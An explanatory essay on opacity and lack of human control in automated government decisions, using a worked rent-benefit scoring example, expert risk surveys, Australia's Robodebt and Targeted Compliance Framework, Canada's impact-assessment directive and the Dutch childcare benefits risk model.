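# Transparency and human agency problems in the inappropriate deployment of artificial intelligence

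## What it means to deploy AI without transparency or human agency

Organisations use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, and armies use it to choose targets. Deploying a system means using it on real cases, and the organisation that does this, the deployer, is often different from the developer that built the software. Critics of such deployments tend to raise two complaints, one about transparency and the other about human agency. Transparency means that people can learn that a system is in use, how it works in general, and why it produced a particular result. Human agency is people's real power to shape a decision, whether they are the official who makes it or the person who has to live with it.

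In this debate, the term "AI" covers both machine learning, where software derives its rules from patterns in past data, and simple automatic calculations that a programmer wrote by hand.

### From data to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her city for help with the rent, and the city's computer gathers its records of her income, address history, and earlier claims. She has never seen this file. It contains two corrections to past claims, one of which resulted from a mistake by the city.

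Software from an outside vendor then turns the file into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely she is to submit a false claim. The formula adds 20 points for a change of address in the past year, 15 for each past correction and 10 for irregular income. Her total is 20 + 30 + 10 = 60.

A score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. A manager has drawn a line at 50 points, and above that line the caseworker's screen shows a recommendation to refuse. The line is a policy choice about whom to inconvenience, even though it looks technical. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 200 of them are dishonest, and the line catches 160 of the dishonest applicants along with 980 of the 9,800 honest ones, or one in ten. The screen then recommends refusal for 1,140 people, of whom only 14 percent were dishonest.

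Next comes the decision. If the caseworker weighs the file and may approve the claim anyway, the software is decision support: it advises a human who formally decides. If no human judgement could change the result, this is an automated decision, even when an employee presses the button. (European law has its own definition, and courts have had to work out where its edges lie.)

The applicant gets a letter saying that she does not meet the conditions, but it does not include her score. She appeals, and the appeals officer sees the same 60 points on the same screen. She will lose again unless somebody looks into the old correction, and her rent comes due in the meantime. A manager who never saw her file made the most important choice, which was to set the line at 50 points.

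### What can stay hidden

The applicant could be ignorant of four different things, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

A woman whose claim failed may not know that the city uses a scoring system. Some governments try to prevent this with an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems they use. But she can't learn from a register entry that the system was used on her, and unless she knows that, she has no reason to ask about it. Even if she knows both of these things, she may not know which records the system uses, how it assigns points, or how often it is wrong. And even with the whole formula, she may not know why her own claim failed, because she lacks the inputs.

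That last piece of knowledge is the one she can use. By comparing the formula with her file, she can see that removing one correction would lower her score to 45 points, below the threshold, so she knows which fact to dispute. A journalist or statistician would care more about how the system works in general, because no individual file shows that 86 percent of flagged applicants are honest.

Deployers can argue for secrecy on the grounds that people who know the criteria can game them. This argument has some force against publishing the exact points a fraud check assigns. It has much less force against disclosing that the check exists or telling someone that it counted against her, but deployers sometimes use it to justify withholding all of this information.

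### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when its workings are hidden from the people who need to understand them. *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, which is useful mainly because each source calls for a different remedy.

The first kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could see the score, but the company treated the weights behind it as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence and required warnings about the tool's limits in future cases. An order to disclose would remove this kind of opacity, at least for an expert reader.

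Reading code is a specialist skill, so disclosing source code does not by itself make a system understandable to most people. In 2016 the French education ministry gave a pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, source code from Admission Post-Bac, the system that matched school-leavers to places in higher education. The ministry sent the code as a paper printout. Hardly any of the applicants could have used it. They needed someone to interpret the code, or an explanation in ordinary language.

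Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the complexity of the model. Her example is a neural network (a large web of simple calculations whose settings come from training data) that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar. The network does not divide the task that way, so even an expert with full access finds no steps in it that correspond to human reasons. One correction always adds 15 points in the rent formula, but in a complex model its effect can depend on every other entry in the file.

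Complexity is a weaker excuse than it seems for not explaining a model's decision, because a deployer can change one entry, run the model again and see whether the result changes. This test doesn't reveal how the model works, but it lets the deployer tell the applicant whether the disputed correction mattered. A deployer who says "nobody can explain the model" may not have run this test.

### The official and the person affected

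Talk of "keeping humans in control" tends to blur the distinction between people who use AI and people affected by those users' decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected written comments from specialists in AI risk, one of whom objected that the survey's own categories blur this distinction. The specialist wrote that a bank using a biased model is exposed to harm, but far less than the person denied a loan, who is subject to the bank's decision and doesn't use the AI.

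Officials have agency when they can depart from what the software recommends, and the people affected have it when they can supply facts before the decision, challenge it afterwards and have it changed. The practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed is called contestability. A formal right of appeal does not provide this ability if the appeal takes a year or the appeal body has no access to the data.

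Either kind of agency can exist without the other. A caseworker may be completely free to overrule the score in a city that hears no appeals. Or the caseworker may have no freedom at all, while an independent tribunal regularly corrects wrong decisions. The second arrangement is better for the applicant, but only if she has the time and stamina to appeal.

Officials also differ in how much agency they have. The manager who set the cutoff at 50 had plenty, while the caseworker may have had none. When the applicant complains, the caseworker can point to the system, the manager to the caseworker's signature and the vendor to the manager's settings. Saeri and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for this kind of arrangement, in which many actors share responsibility and none of them ends up with it.

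### What a human reviewer needs

The usual remedy is to put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. This is a weak requirement because clicking a button can satisfy it. For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result.

Authority means the caseworker may approve a claim with 60 points without suffering for it. A formal power to overrule is worth little if a supervisor questions every use of it. Information means having the underlying file and some idea of how reliable the score is. A caseworker who sees only the words "high risk" will probably not guess that six out of seven people with that label are honest. Competence means being able to judge the case independently, which requires knowing the benefit rules in the rent example and medicine in a hospital.

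The time available for each review is easy to calculate. If one caseworker has to review all 1,140 flagged claims in a month of 20 working days, at seven hours a day, each claim gets a little over seven minutes. That may be enough to confirm that a document is missing, but it is not enough to find out who caused a correction three years ago.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with full authority but no access to the file can only guess. Even when all four conditions are met, the review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence showing that it is wrong. Experiments measuring how often reviewers catch such errors suggest that a human check alone is not a reliable safeguard.

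One rough test is how often reviewers disagree with the software. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the tool is very good, but not in the rent example, where most of the flagged applicants are honest. A caseworker who upholds nearly every flag there is not actually reviewing them.

### Why the two problems are distinct

Transparency and agency are distinct, but each supports the other. The applicant cannot contest a score she has never heard of, and a caseworker who can't see the reasons for the score has no good basis for overruling it. One specialist in the survey by Saeri and colleagues said that hospital clinicians cannot validate or contest a recommendation they don't understand.

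But fixing one problem can leave the other unsolved. The city could publish its formula, send every applicant her file and show her the calculation, while the law still required the caseworker to refuse anyone above 50 points. The applicant could then prove that the correction was the city's mistake, but nobody would have the power to change the result.

A person can also have control over a decision while the system that informs it stays secret. A city might keep its scoring system secret and use it only to pick files for a second look by an experienced caseworker, who reads each one carefully and often clears the applicant. The outcome may well be fair, but the applicant has no chance to correct the record, and if the caseworker makes a mistake, the applicant won't know where to look for it. Loomis's case was closer to this pattern, because the judge had full authority over the sentence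 while the weights stayed secret.

Demanding "explainable AI" does not by itself give a powerless official any authority, nor does requiring a human signature by itself explain the system to people who don't understand it.

### When a deployment is inappropriate

A deployment is inappropriate because of some mix of high stakes, a missing legal basis, a tool unfit for the task, and the lack of any way to contest the result. Opacity and the absence of a human in the loop are not enough on their own, since plenty of software, such as spam filters, has both without causing concern.

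High stakes raise the standard that every other part of a deployment has to meet, especially when the harm is hard to reverse, as with an eviction, a missed treatment or a death. They don't make a deployment inappropriate by themselves, since hospitals make high-stakes decisions all day. The deployer also needs the legal power to decide in this way, however accurate the system is. If the statute requires an individual assessment of each claim, a formula that skips the assessment is unlawful even when its answers are mostly right.

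A tool is often unfit for one job because it is good at a different one. A score that works well for choosing which files to inspect can be useless as proof of fraud, as the 14 percent figure shows. An impact assessment, a written study before deployment of whom a system could harm and how, is meant to catch this. Contestability comes last because it is the safeguard for when the others have failed. Without it, an error stays in place until the deployer, who isn't the one harmed, happens to notice it.

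A fair assessment of an automated tool also has to consider the alternative. Another specialist in the same survey gave the example of eGFR, a statistical estimate of kidney function. Some versions overestimate the kidney function of certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. Yet the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Human caseworkers are also slow and inconsistent, and some are prejudiced. These problems are a good argument for automating some decisions, but not for concealing the automation or closing off appeals, since neither makes the tool more accurate.

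The kidney estimate also shows that a formula can do serious harm without machine learning, so simple calculations belong in this discussion. Several of the cases that shaped the debate involved only automated arithmetic. The difference hardly matters to the applicant, because a hand-written rule can also be secret or unreadable to a layperson, even if it avoids the third of Burrell's problems. It also repeats its mistake in every file it processes. If only sophisticated systems counted, a deployer could avoid scrutiny by describing its software as a spreadsheet.

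### How risk researchers classify and rank the two problems

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It places "Loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. It places "Lack of transparency or interpretability" in a different domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations. That definition concerns difficulty understanding or explaining how a system reaches its decisions.

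Keeping the two apart seems right. The repository's placement of transparency fits the deployments described above less well, because it treats opacity as a shortcoming of the system. That suits Burrell's neural network, but not really a city that leaves the score out of its letters, which is a choice the deployer could make even if the formula were perfectly intelligible. The repository also classifies risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The city's silence would count there as human, intentional and post-deployment.

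The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the same 24 categories. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. The 272 participants took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They estimated how severe the harm from each risk within their expertise would be over five years, and picked the three risks that worried them most.

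Neither problem was among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. They were also not among the five most frequently picked concerns, the fifth of which was picked by 21.6 percent of the experts. Unfamiliarity does not explain these results, since 163 participants claimed expertise in transparency, more than in any other category, and 127 claimed expertise in human agency.

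One participant rated transparency low, arguing that it has no meaningful effect on society in itself and that its consequences are better counted under the risks that follow from it. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same harm twice, but it leaves out the rent applicant's loss of the chance to check the decision, whether or not it was correct.

The ranking also depends on the severity scale. Its top level begins at harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while widespread rights violations affecting thousands of people, which could include a large benefits scandal, belong at the third of five levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that experts expect worse catastrophes from other sources, but it is weak evidence of how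 often people will meet these two problems in ordinary dealings with a city, an employer or an insurer. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations in place.

The participants disagreed about who should prevent the loss of agency. One held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. Another pointed to the developers of general-purpose AI, whose designs determine how much autonomy people keep. The study's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that across all the risks, experts put primary responsibility on those developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and saw users and the affected public as the most vulnerable. They assigned deployers a moderate to high share of responsibility. In the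 rent example, that share looks too low for the city, which chose the tool, set the threshold at 50 and wrote the letter.

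## Welfare debts raised automatically in Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to tell hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money. The programme, which became known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning, and its central calculation was simple enough to do on paper. But the software raised debts that no official had properly checked, and recipients rarely knew how it had calculated the amount. The government had no legal basis for debts that rested on this calculation alone.

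### How income averaging worked

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency. Employers separately report wages to the tax office, often as one total for the year. Comparing the two records is a reasonable way to look for undeclared income, but an annual total does not show when the person earned it.

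Robodebt dealt with this gap by averaging income. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) describes the steps. The software divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and assumed the person had earned that amount in each one. It then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported at the time, and calculated an overpayment if the assumed income was higher.

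Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
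| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850, or 90 percent of the benefit she received. She owes nothing.

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while drawing the same benefit for 13 of those fortnights, would also have a tax record showing A$26,000. His debt of A$5,850 would be real. The calculation gives the same result for both people, so a mismatch between the records isn't proof of a debt.

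Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year differ. After averaging, a student who works full-time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year looks like someone with a steady part-time job. Murphy thought that the responsible minister and senior public servants should have seen this problem without expert help.

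### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. This work was slow, so the department could pursue only a fraction of the mismatches it found. Under Robodebt, the department dropped most of this work and instead sent the recipient a letter that referred to a difference between the two income records and asked them to confirm or update the information. If the recipient did not explain the difference to the department's satisfaction, the department calculated the debt from the averaged figure.

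This reversed the usual rule that whoever claims a debt has to prove it, and gave the job of finding evidence to the party least able to do it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, noted that the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11. A former café worker might therefore need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. The government still had the power to demand records but no longer used it. Some people never saw the letter because they had moved, and others assumed that the government's figure was right.

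Recipients knew that the government said they owed money, so the scheme was not secret like the learned risk scores in some other welfare systems. But they did not know how the government had arrived at the debt. The early letters did not make clear that, without further evidence, the department would divide a year's pay by the number of fortnights. Someone who knew this could have quickly spotted the error.

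To recover the debts, the government deducted money from later benefits, took tax refunds, collected from bank accounts and hired private debt collectors. It unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy. The alleged debts averaged roughly A$4,100 per person, and the people who paid lost an average of close to A$2,000 each.

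### The Amato and Prygodicz cases

Many people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won, and the tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal the ones it lost, so the rulings never produced a public precedent. Each successful appeal cancelled only the appellant's own debt, and the software kept raising others by the same method.

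Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took the matter to the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a debt calculated from averaged tax data. In November 2019, before any trial, the federal government agreed to orders declaring that the demand was not valid, because averaged data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the money. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government statement, credits the court's finding with ending the scheme.

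*Prygodicz*, a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, began that same month and extended the point to everyone in Amato's position. In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million and declared the debts invalid where the government had relied on averaging alone. He called the episode a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He was not persuaded, however, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, writing that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

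### What officials had been told

The government that took office in 2022 set up the Royal Commission under a former judge, Catherine Holmes. The Commission made public many documents that the lawyers in the class action had never received. A second Federal Court judgment, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Commission's account of how the scheme won approval.

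The Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, raised the idea in late 2014. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A policy adviser wrote around the same time that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers in writing that the plan would need legislative change. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the document, agreeing that the two departments should pursue the "necessary policy and legislative change".

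By 3 March the warning no longer appeared. The proposal prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention legal risk or averaging. It also falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In Beach's view, if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017", but the scheme ran for another two and a half years. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

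The software did what its owners had specified, and several people in government knew what was wrong with the specification. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's finding that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did." When staff apply an unlawful rule by hand, they can do harm only as fast as they work, and some will notice that the people they speak to have payslips showing what they actually earned.

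### Compensation

Because of the new documents, two class members sought to reopen the 2021 settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official acts knowing, or not caring, that the act is unlawful and will probably cause harm. The parties reached a further settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether any official committed the wrong.

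The Commonwealth is to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million, made up of A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the claims process and A$13.5 million for legal costs. People from whom the government recovered money on an invalid debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or whose properly recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, with compensation for psychiatric injury capped at A$50,000 and no cap on aggravated damages.

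The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to these debts have been documented. He expected the last individual payments by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings expected from the whole package.

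SBS reported that Holmes had advised against a special compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and had suggested raising income support instead. The class action did get money to people, but this took seven years of litigation and a public inquiry.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia had another automated welfare system running by then, the Targeted Compliance Framework. In force since 2018, it penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. They collect demerit points, and repeated failures can lead to the loss of one week's benefit, then two weeks', and then cancellation. Anyone whose benefit is cancelled gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

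Until April 2022 the law required cancellation once an official found that the jobseeker had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced the word "must" with "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon.

Nobody changed the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, an official still recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

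The cause was more mundane than in Robodebt. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its policy staff had assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. The case is a warning about human review, because every cancellation involved a person who had the file and was competent to read it, but the process had that person consider only one of the two questions in the law.

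A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, against an average of 16 percent of people using the government's main employment service. DEWR had by then repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people. The average of about A$1,445 is close to four weeks of benefit and leaves little to cover the costs of an eviction or a loan taken out to buy food. People who wanted more had to find old records to prove their losses, which the Ombudsman judged unfair because the agency had made the mistake. Jobseekers also got too little written explanation of their penalties, and automatic suspensions made the penalties harder to challenge.

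DEWR's secretary had paused the unlawful cancellations in July 2024 and later paused other penalties, two of which resumed on 26 October 2026. Jobseekers can again lose their payment altogether if it is suspended and they do not then meet a requirement to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Officials can also again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. The cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's first report have not resumed. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once people were involved in the key steps and officials could exercise discretion where the law requires it.

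The 2022 law also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy. More than four years later, it is still a draft. In its update on the October resumption of penalties, DEWR said it was still considering responses to a public consultation on the draft, so the penalties returned before the safeguards were in place.

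The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that DEWR had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. They noted that officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the resumed rules in the year before the pause. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The estimate comes from its own legal analysis and far exceeds the 964 cases the Ombudsman examined, but if even a small part of it is correct, the failure is larger than the official count suggests.

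### Australia's proposals of 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the idea of a framework. The government consulted on it in 2024 and early 2025. techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reported the government's July 2026 announcement that the Attorney-General would lead the work. By September, the government had not introduced a bill.

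Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when automation decided their case and to give them a right to a fast review. High-risk decisions would need oversight by people who could override the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of the systems in use. The register would fill a gap, since the national information commissioner's office found in January that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions and only four said so explicitly on their websites. Bills from outside the government seldom pass without its support, and the Kyabram Free Press, which reported those figures, wrote that the government was unlikely to support this one while preparing its own.

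Kate Chaney MP's main example was an aged care tool that had determined older people's support packages for most of a year. She told Parliament, in a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), that staff could not override the tool even when they believed the result was wrong. Under pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes these as limited to "clearly incorrect" results. Meanwhile, the use of automation is growing. Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards. Parliament passed the bill in August.

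A narrower rule, already passed into law, will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make and what personal information the programs use. It takes effect on 10 December 2026. Someone who receives a debt letter will not learn from such a policy how the agency calculated the debt.

### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

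In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, the committee of ministers in charge of public administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets general rules for federal agencies. The Directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rule-based systems, so it would have applied to income averaging.

Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and the score places the system at one of four levels:

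| Level | Score | Typical effect on people | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must decide |

Other duties increase with the level. The department must publish the assessment, check that its data are accurate, consult its lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the system.

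The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and good safeguards lower the score. A project that starts at 55 percent can drop below 50 this way, moving from Level III to Level II. Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, but at Level II a person is no longer required to make the final decision.

### Whether such rules would have stopped Robodebt

An honest assessment would have placed Robodebt at Level III, because it imposed debts of thousands of dollars on people with little money and did some of them permanent damage. But the assessment relies on officials' honesty, and those who told Cabinet that income assessment would not change could have given the same answer on a questionnaire. They might also have argued that a wrong debt is reversible because the government can refund it, which would match the wording of Level II.

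Having an official make the final decision would have helped only if the official had evidence beyond the averaged figure. An official who saw only that figure could have approved the woman's debt of A$5,850 in good faith. Proper checking was affordable in principle. The scheme raised about 8,300 debts a month, and if obtaining and reading payroll records took three hours per debt, the work would have occupied around 180 full-time staff. But checking would also have eliminated many of the debts, and with them much of the saving that justified the scheme.

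The duty to consult lawyers would have achieved the least, because the lawyers had already given their advice in 2014 and the proposal omitted it. Requiring approval from the top would not have been a reliable barrier either, since Cabinet approved the scheme without seeing the problem. The Directive is also an internal government policy, so ministers can change it or grant exceptions without going to parliament. A statute would be firmer, but the missing Digital Protections Framework shows that a department can fail to fulfil even a statutory duty for years.

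Publishing the calculation had the best chance of stopping the scheme. If the department had been required to describe it in plain words before sending the first letter, welfare lawyers would have recognised the conflict with the fortnightly income test, and they had strong reason to say so publicly. Tribunal members, journalists and opposition politicians could have asked about it in 2015 instead of piecing the method together from clients' letters. Publication might not have stopped a determined minister, but it would have made it much harder to keep the legal question from Cabinet and would have let a claimant like Amato go to court years earlier.

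A public entry describing Robodebt as "data matching to identify overpayments" would have been accurate but would have alerted no one. A useful entry would have stated that, when a recipient sent no payslips, the department would assume equal earnings in every fortnight and treat the result as a debt.

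## Hidden risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff would check by hand. The model combined dozens of characteristics into a score that neither the parents nor the officials handling their files could explain, whereas Robodebt applied a single formula. The model was one part of a larger scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that bankrupted some of them. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

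### How the model scored applications

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare. When Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the model and its effects, the state covered up to 96 percent of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income ones. The tax authority pays this money in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so a mistake in the application can leave a family owing a large sum. The head of the benefits office gave this risk as the reason for the model, which was meant to catch errors before the money was paid.

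*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in July 2020, gives the most detailed description of the model. Staff trained the model on past applications that the office had found to be correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. Training produced a scorecard, a table of points for several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the home and the nursery. Each month the software used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1.

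The Dutch government told parliament in November 2021 that the benefits system checked entitlement using rules separate from the model, which were derived from the law and covered matters such as income and household make-up. Because the model did not test entitlement, an application could satisfy every rule and still get a high score if it resembled applications in which other people had made mistakes.

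Accounts of the cut-off differ. One employee told the regulator that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications, while the office wrote that they in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the highest-scoring ones below that. A hundred a month would come to only 7,200 over six years, but officials handled the files of about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019, so the office's account fits better.

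One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two answers were nine points apart, and applicants without Dutch citizenship were rated the higher risk. The head of the benefits office said that lacking Dutch citizenship was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although news reports have often said that it penalised dual nationality. The office did store and use data on dual nationality elsewhere.

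Citizenship was also the wrong criterion, because a foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The regulator concluded that the office had not needed nationality for this purpose and that using it was discriminatory. The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

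Removing one input from a model does not remove other inputs that act as proxies for it. A 2022 analysis found that an indicator combining age with the citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect, probably because people born in the Netherlands get that number at birth and immigrants get it on arrival. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

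The model also linked its indicators. Two people registered at an address could be a single parent with a child or two adults without a child, so the number of residents meant little without the number of children. These links made it impossible to say how much any one indicator had contributed to scores over time. Most people with the highest scores would have stayed in the top group if a single characteristic had been different. Changing one entry and rerunning the model can reveal the decisive fact in a simple case, but here it would often have revealed none, and a parent would have needed an explanation that covered several factors together.

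### What officials and parents were told

The software approved low-scoring applications automatically. It held back draft decisions on high-scoring applications, which could delay payment, and an official usually wrote to ask for evidence. If the official accepted the evidence, the office paid the benefit with any arrears. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of a high score as a suspension of payments.

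The tax authority wrote that the employee handling a case "does not know why the system selects a case". The employee had two things a reviewer needs, the authority to approve the claim and access to the applicant's papers, but had no information about the reasons for the score.

Officials knew that the computer had picked a file as risky, but they could not see that the suspicion rested partly on citizenship, so they had no reason to discount it. Withholding the reasons for a risk score might help a reviewer judge a file afresh, since an official who reads "not a Dutch citizen" at the top may start looking for fraud. But this would work only if the official treated the file as if it had been selected at random.

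Parents knew even less, and could not have asked about the model because they did not know that it existed. Many who asked which document was missing or which fact was wrong got no answer, and the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021), a page on the central government's website, lists the documents that the government released on 26 November 2021, when the model was eight years old and the cabinet had already fallen. They include a 75-page data protection assessment and a 30-page description of the selection process dating from March 2014.

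### What the model did and what it did not do

The risk model discriminated, but the harm that ruined families came later. A high score by itself led only to a delay, some paperwork and an official's attention.

Most of the financial damage came from how the state applied the law on repayment. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a childcare contract was missing a signature, or if parents paid their own share late or only in part. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

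Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on childcare, and each pays €100 too little of its own share. The low-income family gets 96 percent of its costs reimbursed and has to repay all €11,520. The high-income family gets a third reimbursed and has to repay all €4,000, so the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

Officials' own choices made this worse. They could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office also recorded intent or gross negligence by default, without checking. This second label barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Both families in the example would owe more than €3,000. The fraud operation also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave officials an incentive to reclaim benefits whether or not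 the accusation was right.

Some of the worst discrimination involved no model. After a tip about fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants from the databases. Staff called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A fraud team focused on childcare organisations was interested in nationality because it thought a group of suspects with the same background might be organised. In these cases, staff ran the searches and read the spreadsheets themselves, knowing which characteristic they were using.

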